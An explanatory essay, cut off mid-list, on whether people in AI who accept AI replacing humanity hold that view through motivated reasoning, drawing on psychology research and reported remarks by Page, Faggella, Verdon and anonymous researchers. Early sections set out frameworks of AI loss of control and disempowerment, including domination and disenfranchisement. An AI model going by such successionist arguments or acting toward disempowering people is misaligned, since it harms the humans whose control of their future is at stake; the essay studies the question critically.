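# Motivated reasoning in the acceptance of AI replacing humanity

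## What accepting AI replacement means, and what makes a belief a rationalization

AI replacement means AI systems taking control of the future from humans, or existing in place of humans. Many researchers count it among the worst outcomes AI could have. Some people do not object to it, including some who build advanced AI and some who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Critics argue that these people accept AI replacement because doing so is convenient or comforting, and that they found their arguments afterwards. They may instead have reached their view by weighing the arguments. Deciding between these explanations requires being clear about what these people accept and what makes a belief a rationalization.

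Suppose three engineers at an AI company each say "I'm fine with AI replacing us". Ines has worked on the technology for fifteen years, owns shares in the company, and would find it very hard to conclude that her work endangers everyone. Joe thinks a catastrophe is coming, no longer believes anyone can prevent it, and has slept better since he stopped minding. Ruth did not want to reach this view. She read an argument that the moral worth of a mind does not depend on what it is made of, could not find a flaw in it, and accepted its conclusion.

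### What "fine" and "replacing" can mean

The engineers' sentence could express indifference, approval or resignation. Someone who is indifferent thinks it does not matter whether humans or AIs shape the future. Someone who approves thinks AI replacement would be good, or better than a human future. Someone who is resigned still thinks it would be bad, but expects it and has stopped resisting. Successionism, the worked-out view that AIs may or should succeed humanity, is consistent with indifference or approval.

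These forms of acceptance do not match the engineers' reasons exactly. Joe sounds resigned, but a man in despair can slide into approval, saying that the AIs will be better than we were. Ines might approve or be indifferent. A person can also reach resignation by careful argument, if the evidence really does show that nobody can stop AI replacement. The form of acceptance still matters because it determines which kind of belief a motive would have to influence. Indifference and approval are value judgements, which no observation can settle. Resignation rests on a forecast that AI replacement is coming and resistance is useless, so a motive would have to distort that forecast.

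"Replacing" is just as vague. Humans could lose control of the future and live on, perhaps comfortably, or they could go extinct. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, extinction is one of many ways to lose control, since living people who are unable to come together and choose goals have lost it too. Control also comes in degrees, and it depends on who has it and at what level. For example, someone could lose all say over how the economy runs but keep full say over how she spends her day.

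Chin and colleagues also summarise Bales's earlier division of the ways AI could disempower people without killing them. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement they play the key part in deciding humanity's future. An engineer could accept disenfranchisement but be horrified by domination. Chin and colleagues add that disruption alone may be enough for humans to lose control without any AI gaining it, in which case nothing would have replaced them.

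It also matters whether anyone chose the handover. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous, yet he allows that a wiser future humanity might decide, after reflection, to hand over to AIs. He contrasts this with "handover to moloch", where Moloch is a nickname for competition that drives everyone to a result nobody wanted. He objects that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then assume the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good.

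The bold claim goes much further than the modest one. Ruth's argument about what minds are made of supports the modest claim, but it gives no support to the idea that whichever system wins a race between companies would have a mind worth having. If Ruth holds the bold claim on the strength of that argument, something else is also contributing to her belief. It might be a motive, or it might just be carelessness.

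### Motivated reasoning and its limit

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion because the person wants it to be true or finds it comforting. Most later research starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to think longer and more carefully, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer.

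Kunda argues that people with directional goals cannot simply decide what to believe. They search memory for beliefs and rules that could support the conclusion they want, and combine them into new beliefs where the old ones fall short. They believe they are being fair because they don't notice that they would have recalled different material if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

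On the same account, people draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Kunda cites an experiment in which she, Sanitioso and Fong led some extraverts and introverts to believe that extraversion was beneficial, and others that introversion was. Both groups came to see themselves as having more of the favoured trait, but in every condition the extraverts still saw themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In another study, heavy caffeine consumers who read that caffeine promoted disease found fewer strengths in the research than people with less reason to be concerned, but they could still tell its stronger methods from its weaker ones.

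Because of this limit, even respectable arguments for accepting AI replacement do not show that the person making them is free of motivated reasoning. A motivated reasoner will have arguments too, since motivated reasoning works by producing them.

Later research has supported some parts of Kunda's account better than others. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report that selective memory, which she put near the centre, is a small effect overall and varies considerably between studies. The clearest evidence is for biased evaluation, in which people judge information more favourably when it suits them. This bias seems to be most common where information is ambiguous, as it is about the worth of minds that do not exist yet. Hutmacher and colleagues also think that how far a matter touches people's identity best predicts how strongly they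 engage in motivated reasoning. If so, Ines's idea of who she is may bias her more than her shares do.

### Rationalization, and what it is not

A rationalization is a sincerely held belief whose stated reasons neither produced it nor sustain it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's 2015 blog post *A Theory of Rationalization* gives four conditions. The person believes a claim, tries to justify it explicitly to herself or others, and in doing so comes to accept some justification as the rational ground of her belief. The fourth condition is that the causes of the belief are very different from that ground.

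Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe how a wish can distort a person's search for reasons. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill, and she wants to keep it. She thinks that a man who can't hand out correct change shouldn't be selling papers, that he has sold her wet papers before, and that almost everyone keeps the extra. If she had seen somebody else pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Her wish for the money is a "distorting factor" because it makes her favour the conclusion that keeping it is permissible, and then lowers her standard for arguments supporting that conclusion, even though the wish is no evidence for it.

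A person can start with a favoured conclusion without rationalizing. For example, a reader who looks for flaws in a study of the health benefits of ice cream because ice cream manufacturers produced the study has good grounds for suspicion.

If Ines privately thought AI replacement was monstrous but said otherwise to keep her job, she would be lying. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from their definition of rationalization.

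Wishful thinking usually means coming to believe that something is likely because one wants it to be true. For example, an engineer might conclude that AI carries little risk because she wants to keep working. An engineer who comes to approve of AI replacement may instead keep her frightening forecast and change her mind about whether the outcome would be bad. Kunda describes a similar change in a 1960 study by McGuire. After he persuaded people that certain events were more likely, they came to see those events as more desirable. Kunda presumes that they wanted the future to look pleasant.

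Ordinary error is the hardest to distinguish from rationalization. People can reason badly without having anything to gain, just because a conclusion fits what they already believe. In the 1970s critics argued that this could explain all the evidence for motivated reasoning. Kunda replied that some findings are hard to explain this way. For instance, in experiments on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, or of acting against a belief), people did not change their attitudes when a tranquillizer had reduced their arousal. Hutmacher and colleagues still consider the distinction a problem, because people so often already believe what they want to be true. If Ruth has believed since her student days that only happiness matters, a future full of happy AIs would look good to her whether or not she worked in the AI industry.

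Rationalizers, then, are usually sincere, so asking Ines whether she really means it won't help much. D'Cruz disagrees in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, treating rationalization as closer to a performance than to a belief. Many philosophers think truth regulates our deliberation about what to believe, and D'Cruz's view responds to the difficulty of reconciling that with a thought like "I'm only a social smoker, so I won't get cancer". If some acceptance of AI replacement is pretence of this kind, we would expect people to drop it once something they cared about depended on it.

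Among sincere beliefs, rationalization contrasts with reason-based conviction, which a person holds because of the arguments for it and would keep without any motive to hold it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two hypothetical tests. The first is whether the person would have been about as confident if they had never come across the justifications they give. The second is whether they would have found those justifications too weak if they had never wanted the conclusion. A yes to either points to rationalization, but the tests don't define it, because even a determined rationalizer sometimes runs out of arguments and sometimes finds a good one.

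One belief can also have both sources. If the arguments alone would have left a person leaning slightly towards a view, she may end up moderately confident of it because she likes it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also describe "basis shifting", where someone starts out biased, looks into the question, and happens to find fully satisfactory grounds, which then become the real basis of the belief. Ines could have first believed the view because she needed to, and now believe it for Ruth's reasons. The reverse could have happened to Ruth if she has since taken a job that makes it harder for her to change her mind.

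Ruth's original route is also plausible. Some philosophers have accepted Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that few of them wanted to find it convincing.

### The suspicion as an argument

Kulveit voices the suspicion about builders and about those who dread catastrophe. Most people who work on AI capabilities know the basic arguments that AI is dangerous, he writes, and they speed it up all the same, although almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Catastrophe, for its part, is painful to think about, which gives people an incentive to play it down or see it in a kinder light. He deliberately sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why it might spread. Written out in full, the suspicion has four premises:

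1. People who accept AI replacement have a motive to accept it.
2. A motive of that kind can produce a belief of that kind.
3. In these people, it did.
4. A belief that arises in that way deserves less trust.

If all four hold, these people's acceptance deserves less trust. It does not follow that AI replacement would be bad.

Evidence for a motive is mostly evidence about people's circumstances, such as what they earn and own, how much their self-respect depends on the work, and how much dread they live with. It needs a comparison group, because if people with no stake in AI accept replacement just as often, the motive explains little. It also has to show that acceptance in particular would satisfy the motive. Kulveit himself says that successionism is one of the less common ways for builders to justify their work to themselves. They can also tell themselves that the risk is not that high,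 or that it is better for the good guys to get there first. There are also motives to reject replacement, since most people, as he notes, want their children to inherit the future.

We need experiments to find out whether such a motive can produce such a belief, and they have to measure how far a wish can move a judgement of value. The shifts found in the laboratory are often small. Dunning, Story and Tan told people that either social skills or task skills were what counted for success in business, and the largest average shift in self-ratings that Kunda found in their results was 4.3 points on a 100-point percentile scale. Going from ordinary attachment to humanity's future to being content without it is a much larger change. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest how small biases could produce it. Philosophical reasoning passes through many judgements of what seems plausible, and a person with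 a slight bias at each of them can end up very far from where she would otherwise have been. This is reasonable, but testing it would mean following people through a long train of thought.

The third premise needs the most evidence. A general human tendency does not show that Ines gave way to it. It would help to know whether she held the belief before taking the job, and whether it weakens once she has nothing left to lose. The order matters because people who already hold the view may choose the work, which is selection. Kulveit's essay explains how an idea could spread through a population, so it cannot supply this information about Ines.

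Researchers would also have to distinguish the influence of wishes from that of prior beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 attempt by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people separately whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the quality of a fictitious study, some of them without knowing its results. Both their wishes and their prior beliefs biased their judgments. This design still leaves room for doubt, because a person's wish may have caused the prior belief.

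Critics of successionism have their own motives for accepting the third premise. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that assuming too quickly that other people are rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, an excuse for dismissing their views.

The last premise needs a philosophical argument about how a belief's origin affects its credibility. Some may dispute the premise because they think only the quality of the arguments for a belief matters.

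## Who in AI accepts replacement, and how common the view is

Several people in AI have said that they accept AI replacement, and others report hearing colleagues accept it in private. A person's own published words are the best evidence that they hold the view. A named witness's account is weaker, though readers can at least ask what the witness stands to gain from it. An anonymous remark in a journalist's report is weaker still, since outsiders can't find out the speaker's job, what shares they own or when they came to hold the view, which they would need to know to judge the speaker's motives.

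### Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk

The best-known case is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. He argued about AI with Elon Musk at a party Musk gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, where the physicist Max Tegmark was a guest. According to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. His main worries were that paranoia about AI would delay all this or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who treats a life form as inferior because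 it is made of silicon.

In Tegmark's account, Page approves of AI replacement as part of a future he expects to go well. Tegmark does not report him saying that humans would die out or that their extinction would be acceptable.

Musk's own version is harsher. According to Reuters, he testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". If Page did say that, he was accepting human extinction. Fortune (2026) reported another part of the testimony that is closer to Tegmark's account, in which Musk said that Page predicted AI would bring utopia and that Musk feared Page wasn't taking the risks seriously.

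Musk had reasons to make Page sound bad. He testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, and that he wanted it to be an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google. The more alarming Page's view was, the better Musk's reason for founding a charity, and the lawsuit depends on whether OpenAI betrayed that charity. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that Musk sued to squash a rival to his own AI company, xAI. Musk and Page had also fallen out. Business Insider, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), reported that their disagreement about AI had apparently ended their friendship. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google.

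Tegmark wasn't neutral either. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI, and at its conference six months before the party, Musk had pledged to fund an AI safety research programme. But Tegmark published his account within about two years of the party, whereas Musk testified almost eleven years after it. Tegmark also describes Page as thoughtful and friendly, and counts Page's position among three that people should take seriously. Where the two versions differ, Tegmark's is safer to rely on. None of these reports includes Page's side, although CNN asked Google for comment.

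Page's stake in AI was very large. Google owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Tegmark guessed that if superintelligent digital life ever filled the universe in his lifetime, it would be because of Page's decisions. Page would have had a lot to lose by concluding that such life was a threat. But a large stake evidently doesn't determine a person's view, since Musk has one too and objects to AI replacement. He told the jury that AI "could also kill us all," and the judge called it ironic that he was building his own AI company despite these risks.

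### Jaron Lanier's dinner companions

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by David Price about people he calls the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", who are untroubled by the idea that AIs might push humanity aside. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints long passages from it. Price considers this a niche position with some influential believers. He counts Page among them and describes him as wanting to "let the best minds win", which goes further than Tegmark's account of the party. Price also interviewed believers, including the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton, who accepts human extinction if humans really are holding the universe back.

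Price asked Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and Microsoft researcher, how common the idea was. Lanier said that AI researchers commonly expressed such views wherever they gathered. He had heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes a person too committed to the human species. They thought these parents had been infected by a "mind virus" and favoured people over AI when humanity ought to get out of the way.

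The people Lanier describes approve of AI replacement and accuse parents of motivated reasoning on the subject, because parents love their children. Critics of successionism similarly distrust AI builders because they love their work. Each side can easily make this accusation against the other, so it can't settle the matter without evidence about particular people.

Lanier is a named source, but he doesn't identify the people he heard, so we can't tell what stakes they have. He thinks the idea is "crazy", and people tend to remember outrageous remarks better than dull ones, so he may overestimate how often it comes up. He also told Price that only a small number of people hold the belief, though some of them have great influence. The idea could still be a staple of conversation, because people will happily discuss a provocative idea that hardly any of them believe.

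### The Worthy Successor symposium

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. About 100 people attended one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025), which summarises a Wired report. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended another, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

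Faggella, one of those speakers, asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and of humanity as the torch that carries it for now. If AI could spread the flame much further, and create bliss and kinds of moral value that humans can't imagine, he thought we should consider letting it. He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with tying morality forever to "23 chromosomes". The audience applauded loudly.

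Faggella states his approval in his own words, but only for a worthy successor. His view is close to what Kulveit calls the modest claim, that some form of succession may one day be desirable. Someone could agree with Faggella's talk and still want to stop every AI system that companies are likely to build in the next twenty years. His stake also differs from that of people who build AI. As a market researcher, he doesn't have to justify having built anything, but he organises symposia about the idea and would lose something by giving it up.

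Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Samuel takes this as a sign that the view is gaining influence and is no longer fringe. Attendance alone is weak evidence of that, though, because opponents came too. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, the organiser, answered that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. He may have been joking, but he seems to think his own view is rare outside such gatherings.

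Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests disagreed. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher at one of the major AI companies went further and said he would be okay "on the cosmic level" if humans didn't survive at all, because AIs have learned from human text and so the human spirit will in some sense live on.

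His reason doesn't quite fit the indifference that "okay" suggests. If he thought it made no difference whether humans or AIs shaped the future, he wouldn't need anything human to live on in the machines. He seems to want some continuity with humanity and to believe that training on human text provides it. That belief may have led him to accept replacement, or he may have found it afterwards as a consolation. He works for an AI company, so he has an obvious stake, which makes him the closest match in these reports to the imaginary engineer Ines. But Samuel could not name him, and she doesn't say what he works on or whether he thought this way before he took the job.

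Samuel connects the symposium with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for developing advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". On its website, the movement says it has no affinity for biological humans or even the structure of the human mind, according to a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Business Insider. These statements express at least indifference to humanity's replacement. Verdon is also a builder, whose company aims to make the world's most efficient computers.

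Support for Verdon or e/acc doesn't show that someone would accept AI replacement. According to Vox, the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", Garry Tan of the startup accelerator Y Combinator invested in Verdon's company, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me". All three have money or careers in AI. But an investor can like e/acc because he wants faster growth and less regulation, and Altman's remark is a boast about speed.

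### Jasmine Sun's conversations

Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, said on a podcast by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she had interviewed researchers at the leading AI laboratories off the record, for about an hour each. She asked them how hopeful or worried they were about AI, and what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Most said they had no idea. She found wide agreement that many people would lose their jobs in the next few years, and she says it is not uncommon for laboratory researchers to put the chance that AI kills everybody at about 10%.

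When Sun asked why they were building it anyway, the more common answer was that if AI goes well, people will live longer and happier lives. Many also said that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, so they might as well help make it safer and get a share of the money. People who give these answers are justifying their work without accepting AI replacement, since they still hope that things turn out well for humans. This fits Kulveit's remark that successionism is one of the less common ways for builders to justify their work.

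The remarks Sun reports in favour of AI replacement come from casual conversations with people she calls prominent and influential in AI. At a conference workshop, one man said that everyone there was worrying about what would happen to humans, but he worried that "the monkeys" (humans) would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving. Another man told her on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

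Sun interprets remarks like the second as indifference. She may be right, but finding something interesting is different from valuing it. An astronomer can find distant galaxies more interesting than her neighbours and still care whether the neighbours die. Sun doesn't identify either man or say whether either builds AI, so readers can't tell what stake they have.

They may not have meant it, either. Sun's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that people who talk like this are posturing or being ironic. Sun accepted that there is some hyperbole, but said she takes such jokes seriously because they let people express things that feel taboo, and because they change behaviour. Her evidence was that many young workers had told her they sought jobs at AI laboratories because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass". That is a good reason to take the underclass joke seriously, but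 it doesn't show that a man who jokes about monkeys would act to put AIs in charge.

Sun also describes a fashion for "vice signalling", in which startups such as Mechanize advertise that they will replace all human labour. Where shocking people brings status, some will claim to accept AI replacement without believing it, which would be lying rather than rationalizing.

Resignation is almost absent from these reports. The speakers approve of replacement or sound indifferent, and several are cheerful. Researchers who think somebody will build superintelligence regardless come closest to resignation, but expecting the technology to arrive is different from expecting it to replace us, and many of them think they can still make it go better. Reporters may find gloomy people less newsworthy than someone who looks forward to the end of humanity. The reports are much better evidence about builders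 than about people like Joe, who stopped minding because he thought nobody could prevent a catastrophe.

### How common the view is

Price, Lanier and Sun all think only a minority hold the view. Sun says she doesn't think it is common even within AI labs. Samuel's claim that it is not a fringe view doesn't really contradict them, because she is mostly writing about influence, and a small number of people can have a lot of influence.

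Sun's judgement deserves the most weight because she interviewed laboratory staff about their views in general, whereas Samuel went to an event for people interested in a successor to humanity. Sun also spoke to staff off the record, which makes it easier for people to admit to a taboo view. But some of her interviewees were friends or acquaintances, and she doesn't say how many there were or whether she asked each of them about AI replacement.

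A small sample is much better at ruling out that a majority holds a view than that a minority does. Suppose an interviewer had picked 20 researchers at random and each had answered frankly. If half of all researchers accepted AI replacement, the chance that none of the 20 did would be about one in a million. If 5% accepted it, the chance would be 36%. Interviews like these are therefore decent evidence that the view is not the norm, but they can't show whether one researcher in a hundred or one in ten holds it.

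A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten mentions "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who would find it acceptable for AI to supplant humanity. The commenter presents this as fact but cites no survey, and there doesn't seem to be a published one behind it. The figure could be an impression from conversations or a guess. It is also unclear who counts, since "people in AI development" could mean a few thousand laboratory researchers or everyone who writes software that uses AI. The figure shouldn't be treated as evidence until someone can say who was asked and what the question was.

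The share of people in AI who hold utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, is also a poor measure of how many accept replacement. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a large fraction of people involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, and that some might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. Even if the first claim is true, a utilitarian would also have to believe that AIs can be happy, that they would be happier than the people they replaced, and that the systems likely to replace people would be happy ones. A utilitarian who doubts that AIs can feel anything should regard replacement by them as the loss of everything valuable.

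Surveys in which AI researchers estimate the probability of human extinction don't measure acceptance, because people with the same forecast can feel very differently about it. Three researchers might all put the chance of extinction at 10%, though one works on safety because the number horrifies her, another thinks the risk is worth taking to cure disease, and a third wouldn't mind if it happened. Sun's interviews suggest that this problem arises in practice, because she found estimates of about 10% among people who mostly hoped for a good human future.

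The answers could even be misleading, because anyone who thinks AI replacement would be wonderful has no reason to count it as a catastrophe. According to Tegmark, Page thought the outcome was almost certain to be good. If asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, he would presumably have given a low number, and a reader of the results might have assumed his views were ordinary. Asking whether advanced AI will be good or bad in the long run has the same flaw, since "very good" might mean that humans flourish or that something better has replaced them.

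Measuring acceptance would require asking people directly about replacement, and no published survey appears to have done this with AI researchers, laboratory staff or the general public. Samuel writes that most people are definitely not okay with humanity's disappearance, which is very likely true, but she cites no poll.

A survey of how many people in AI accept replacement would be hard to write, because the answer may depend on the kind of replacement respondents imagine. Scott Alexander describes two scenarios on Astral Codex Ten. In one, AIs much like humans but smarter live alongside us for a while, then settle the galaxy with their own art, philosophy and political squabbles, while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He says he could take either side of the dispute between Page and Musk depending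 on the scenario, so he could honestly answer yes or no if asked only whether AI replacement is acceptable. He would be most willing to accept AIs that did not replace us by force, and he doubts that AIs he would be comfortable with will appear by default.

A survey of how many people in AI accept replacement would have to specify what happens to humans, what the AIs are like and whether anyone agreed to the handover. It would also have to separate people who welcome the outcome from those who don't care and those who have given up. Respondents would need to trust that their employers could never see their answers. Even then, a result of 3% or 4% would be hard to interpret, because in most surveys a few people answer carelessly or as a joke.

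The most obvious way to test whether AI builders accept humanity's replacement because of motivated reasoning is to compare them with people who understand AI equally well but have no stake in it. Nobody can make that comparison without a survey.

The known cases can't substitute for the missing comparison. Page is famous, Faggella and Verdon promote their ideas, and the anonymous speakers were happy to shock a writer at a party or on a walk. The suspicion of motivated reasoning is mainly about people who quietly came to accept AI replacement so they could keep working, and they would have little reason to tell a journalist about it.

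## Cognitive dissonance in people who build what they think is dangerous

An engineer who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, yet works on advancing it, has to cope with the conflict between her belief and her work. Critics who suspect that such people accept AI replacement for comfort often appeal to cognitive dissonance, a theory that Leon Festinger set out in 1957 and that became one of the most influential in psychology. More recently, psychologists have failed to reproduce its standard laboratory result, and an independent scholar has used Festinger's own papers to attack its most famous case study.

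### From conflict to relief

Festinger's theory is about cognitions, which include a person's beliefs, her values and her knowledge of what she is doing. A builder may have three relevant ones: she is building advanced AI, advanced AI may well replace humanity, and that would be terrible. She could hold any two comfortably, but if she holds all three, she knows she may well be helping to bring about something terrible.

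The conflict makes the engineer uncomfortable, more so when the cognitions matter more to her, and she wants to relieve that discomfort. She could change her behavior by leaving her job. She could change a belief by deciding that the risk is tiny or that replacement would be fine. She could add a belief that helps reconcile the others, such as that her presence makes the technology safer. Or she could play down the conflict by telling herself that one engineer hardly matters and thinking about something else. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of Paul, who eats meat against his own values and might feel better by convincing himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals.

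Festinger expected people to change whichever cognition is least resistant to change. A person can't change what she did last year, and she will find it hard to change what she does now if she would lose a lot by stopping. A belief about the world is hard to change when the evidence for it is in plain view, or when giving it up would mean giving up many other beliefs. Without this part of the theory, dissonance could explain any belief that makes a builder feel better, but not why she adopted that belief rather than another.

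The classic experiment is by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. They gave people a boring task, then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to say that it was enjoyable. According to *The effects of behaviour on attitudes* (2011), people offered $1 later liked the task more than people offered $20 did, and more than a control group who didn't have to say anything about it. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to say something false, while people who had done it for $1 had no such excuse and so came to believe what they had said.

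By this logic, a large salary should reduce the pressure on Ines, the imaginary engineer with fifteen years in the industry and shares in her company, because she can tell herself that she does the work for the money. Critics of AI builders usually assume that the more someone earns from AI, the more it distorts her beliefs. They may be right, but dissonance wouldn't explain it.

Dissonance theorists also describe effort justification, in which people value something more because they worked or suffered for it. After fifteen years of work, Ines might think very highly of AI systems for this reason, but being proud of them is very different from wanting them to replace humanity.

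### The failed replication

In later experiments, researchers usually varied choice instead of pay. They asked students to write in favour of something the students opposed, and reminded only some of them that they were free to refuse. Students who felt free to refuse had no outside excuse for what they wrote, so researchers expected them to change their minds more.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest test of this prediction. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who had found a very large effect with only ten people in each group. In the new study, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants, of whom 3,822 remained in the main analysis. Two groups wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees at their own university. One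 group was reminded that it could refuse, while the other was simply told to write them. A third group suggested other topics for the university to look into.

The reminder made students feel much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their attitudes. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree with the policy) to 9 (strongly agree), students averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it. The group who wrote about other topics averaged 2.14, so arguing for the policy seems to have made students slightly less opposed to it.

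Dissonance may not have caused even that small shift, because the students could have persuaded themselves just by thinking up arguments. Those who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and inner conflict, as Festinger would have expected. But the more uncomfortable they had felt, the less they favoured the policy, which is odd if discomfort changes people's minds. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they hadn't designed the study to examine feelings. Students who had come to favour the policy may also have remembered the writing as less unpleasant.

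If self-persuasion is the right explanation, builders who defend AI replacement in conversation could talk themselves into accepting it even if they feel no guilt.

Several psychologists objected to the replication, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) responds to them. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones had pointed out that students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues accepted that these students felt freer than low-choice participants in most earlier studies, but found nine studies in which such participants had felt even freer. Researchers had counted all nine as support for the theory.

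Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued against their own view, those who felt freer became more favourable to the policy. Dissonance theory predicts this, but the result could also arise because students with strong opinions felt less free when writing against them and were less likely to change their minds.

Sleegers and colleagues then examined 104 earlier experiments of this kind. The average group had about 17 people, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. A study needs about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and none of the 104 had that many. The older literature is therefore weak evidence despite its many experiments.

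The researchers don't claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance, since they tested only one way of producing it, but they worry that the theory is too loose for anyone to disprove. When people don't change their attitudes, a defender of the theory can say that they relieved the dissonance in a way nobody measured, such as deciding that the matter was trivial. Claims about AI builders have the same weakness. A defender can say that dissonance led a builder to approve of AI replacement or, if she doesn't approve, that she relieved the dissonance some other way.

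Even if dissonance caused the whole shift, writing the arguments moved students by only about half a point on a nine-point scale, and they still firmly opposed the policy. The students wrote for five minutes, while Ines has spent fifteen years building AI, so the pressure on her could be far greater. But nobody has shown that the effect keeps growing over years.

### The flying saucer group

Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had introduced many readers to dissonance through *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a book about a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. When neither came, she announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had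 avoided publicity before the prediction failed now sought it, because winning converts helped them keep believing.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from the researchers' unsealed notes that this story is false and that the researchers knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, got the prophecy into a magazine in September 1954, and the notes record Martin saying that her job until the cataclysm was to gather recruits. After the prophecy failed, the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 later volumes of her teachings defends the prophecy.

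Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered. Martin believed that Riecken, whom she called Brother Henry, had a special spiritual status. On the night of the failure, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. When he returned and said his doubts were gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the light.

While outside, Riecken had asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead, who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, said that he had "cut every bridge" and couldn't "afford to doubt". It sounds very much as if his sacrifices were keeping his belief alive, but he was answering someone who had just begged him for reassurance, so it is hard to know what he would have said or thought unprompted.

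Kelly concedes that members kept up the belief for several days. He also uses a strict standard, counting only belief in Martin's own prophecy. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in aliens and psychic messages, so Festinger could have replied that they gave up the date, the belief least resistant to change, and kept the rest. But he could also have claimed support for the theory if they had kept the date.

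*When Prophecy Fails* describes a group that expected a catastrophic flood. When it didn't come, their leader announced a message that the light they had spread had saved the world. This was the best-known example of people relieving an unbearable conflict with a grand new story. Critics think some people who build AI they consider dangerous have done much the same. If Kelly is right, the group's story needed a researcher's help to get started and didn't last.

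### Kulveit's hypothesis

Jan Kulveit applied dissonance to AI in October 2025. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he describes five tensions that he thinks successionist ideas can relieve:

1. Most people who work on AI capabilities know the basic arguments that AI is dangerous, but they want to think of themselves as good.
2. AI progress threatens things people value in their own lives, such as being useful and creating things, so they grieve in advance.
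3. An existential catastrophe is dreadful to think about.
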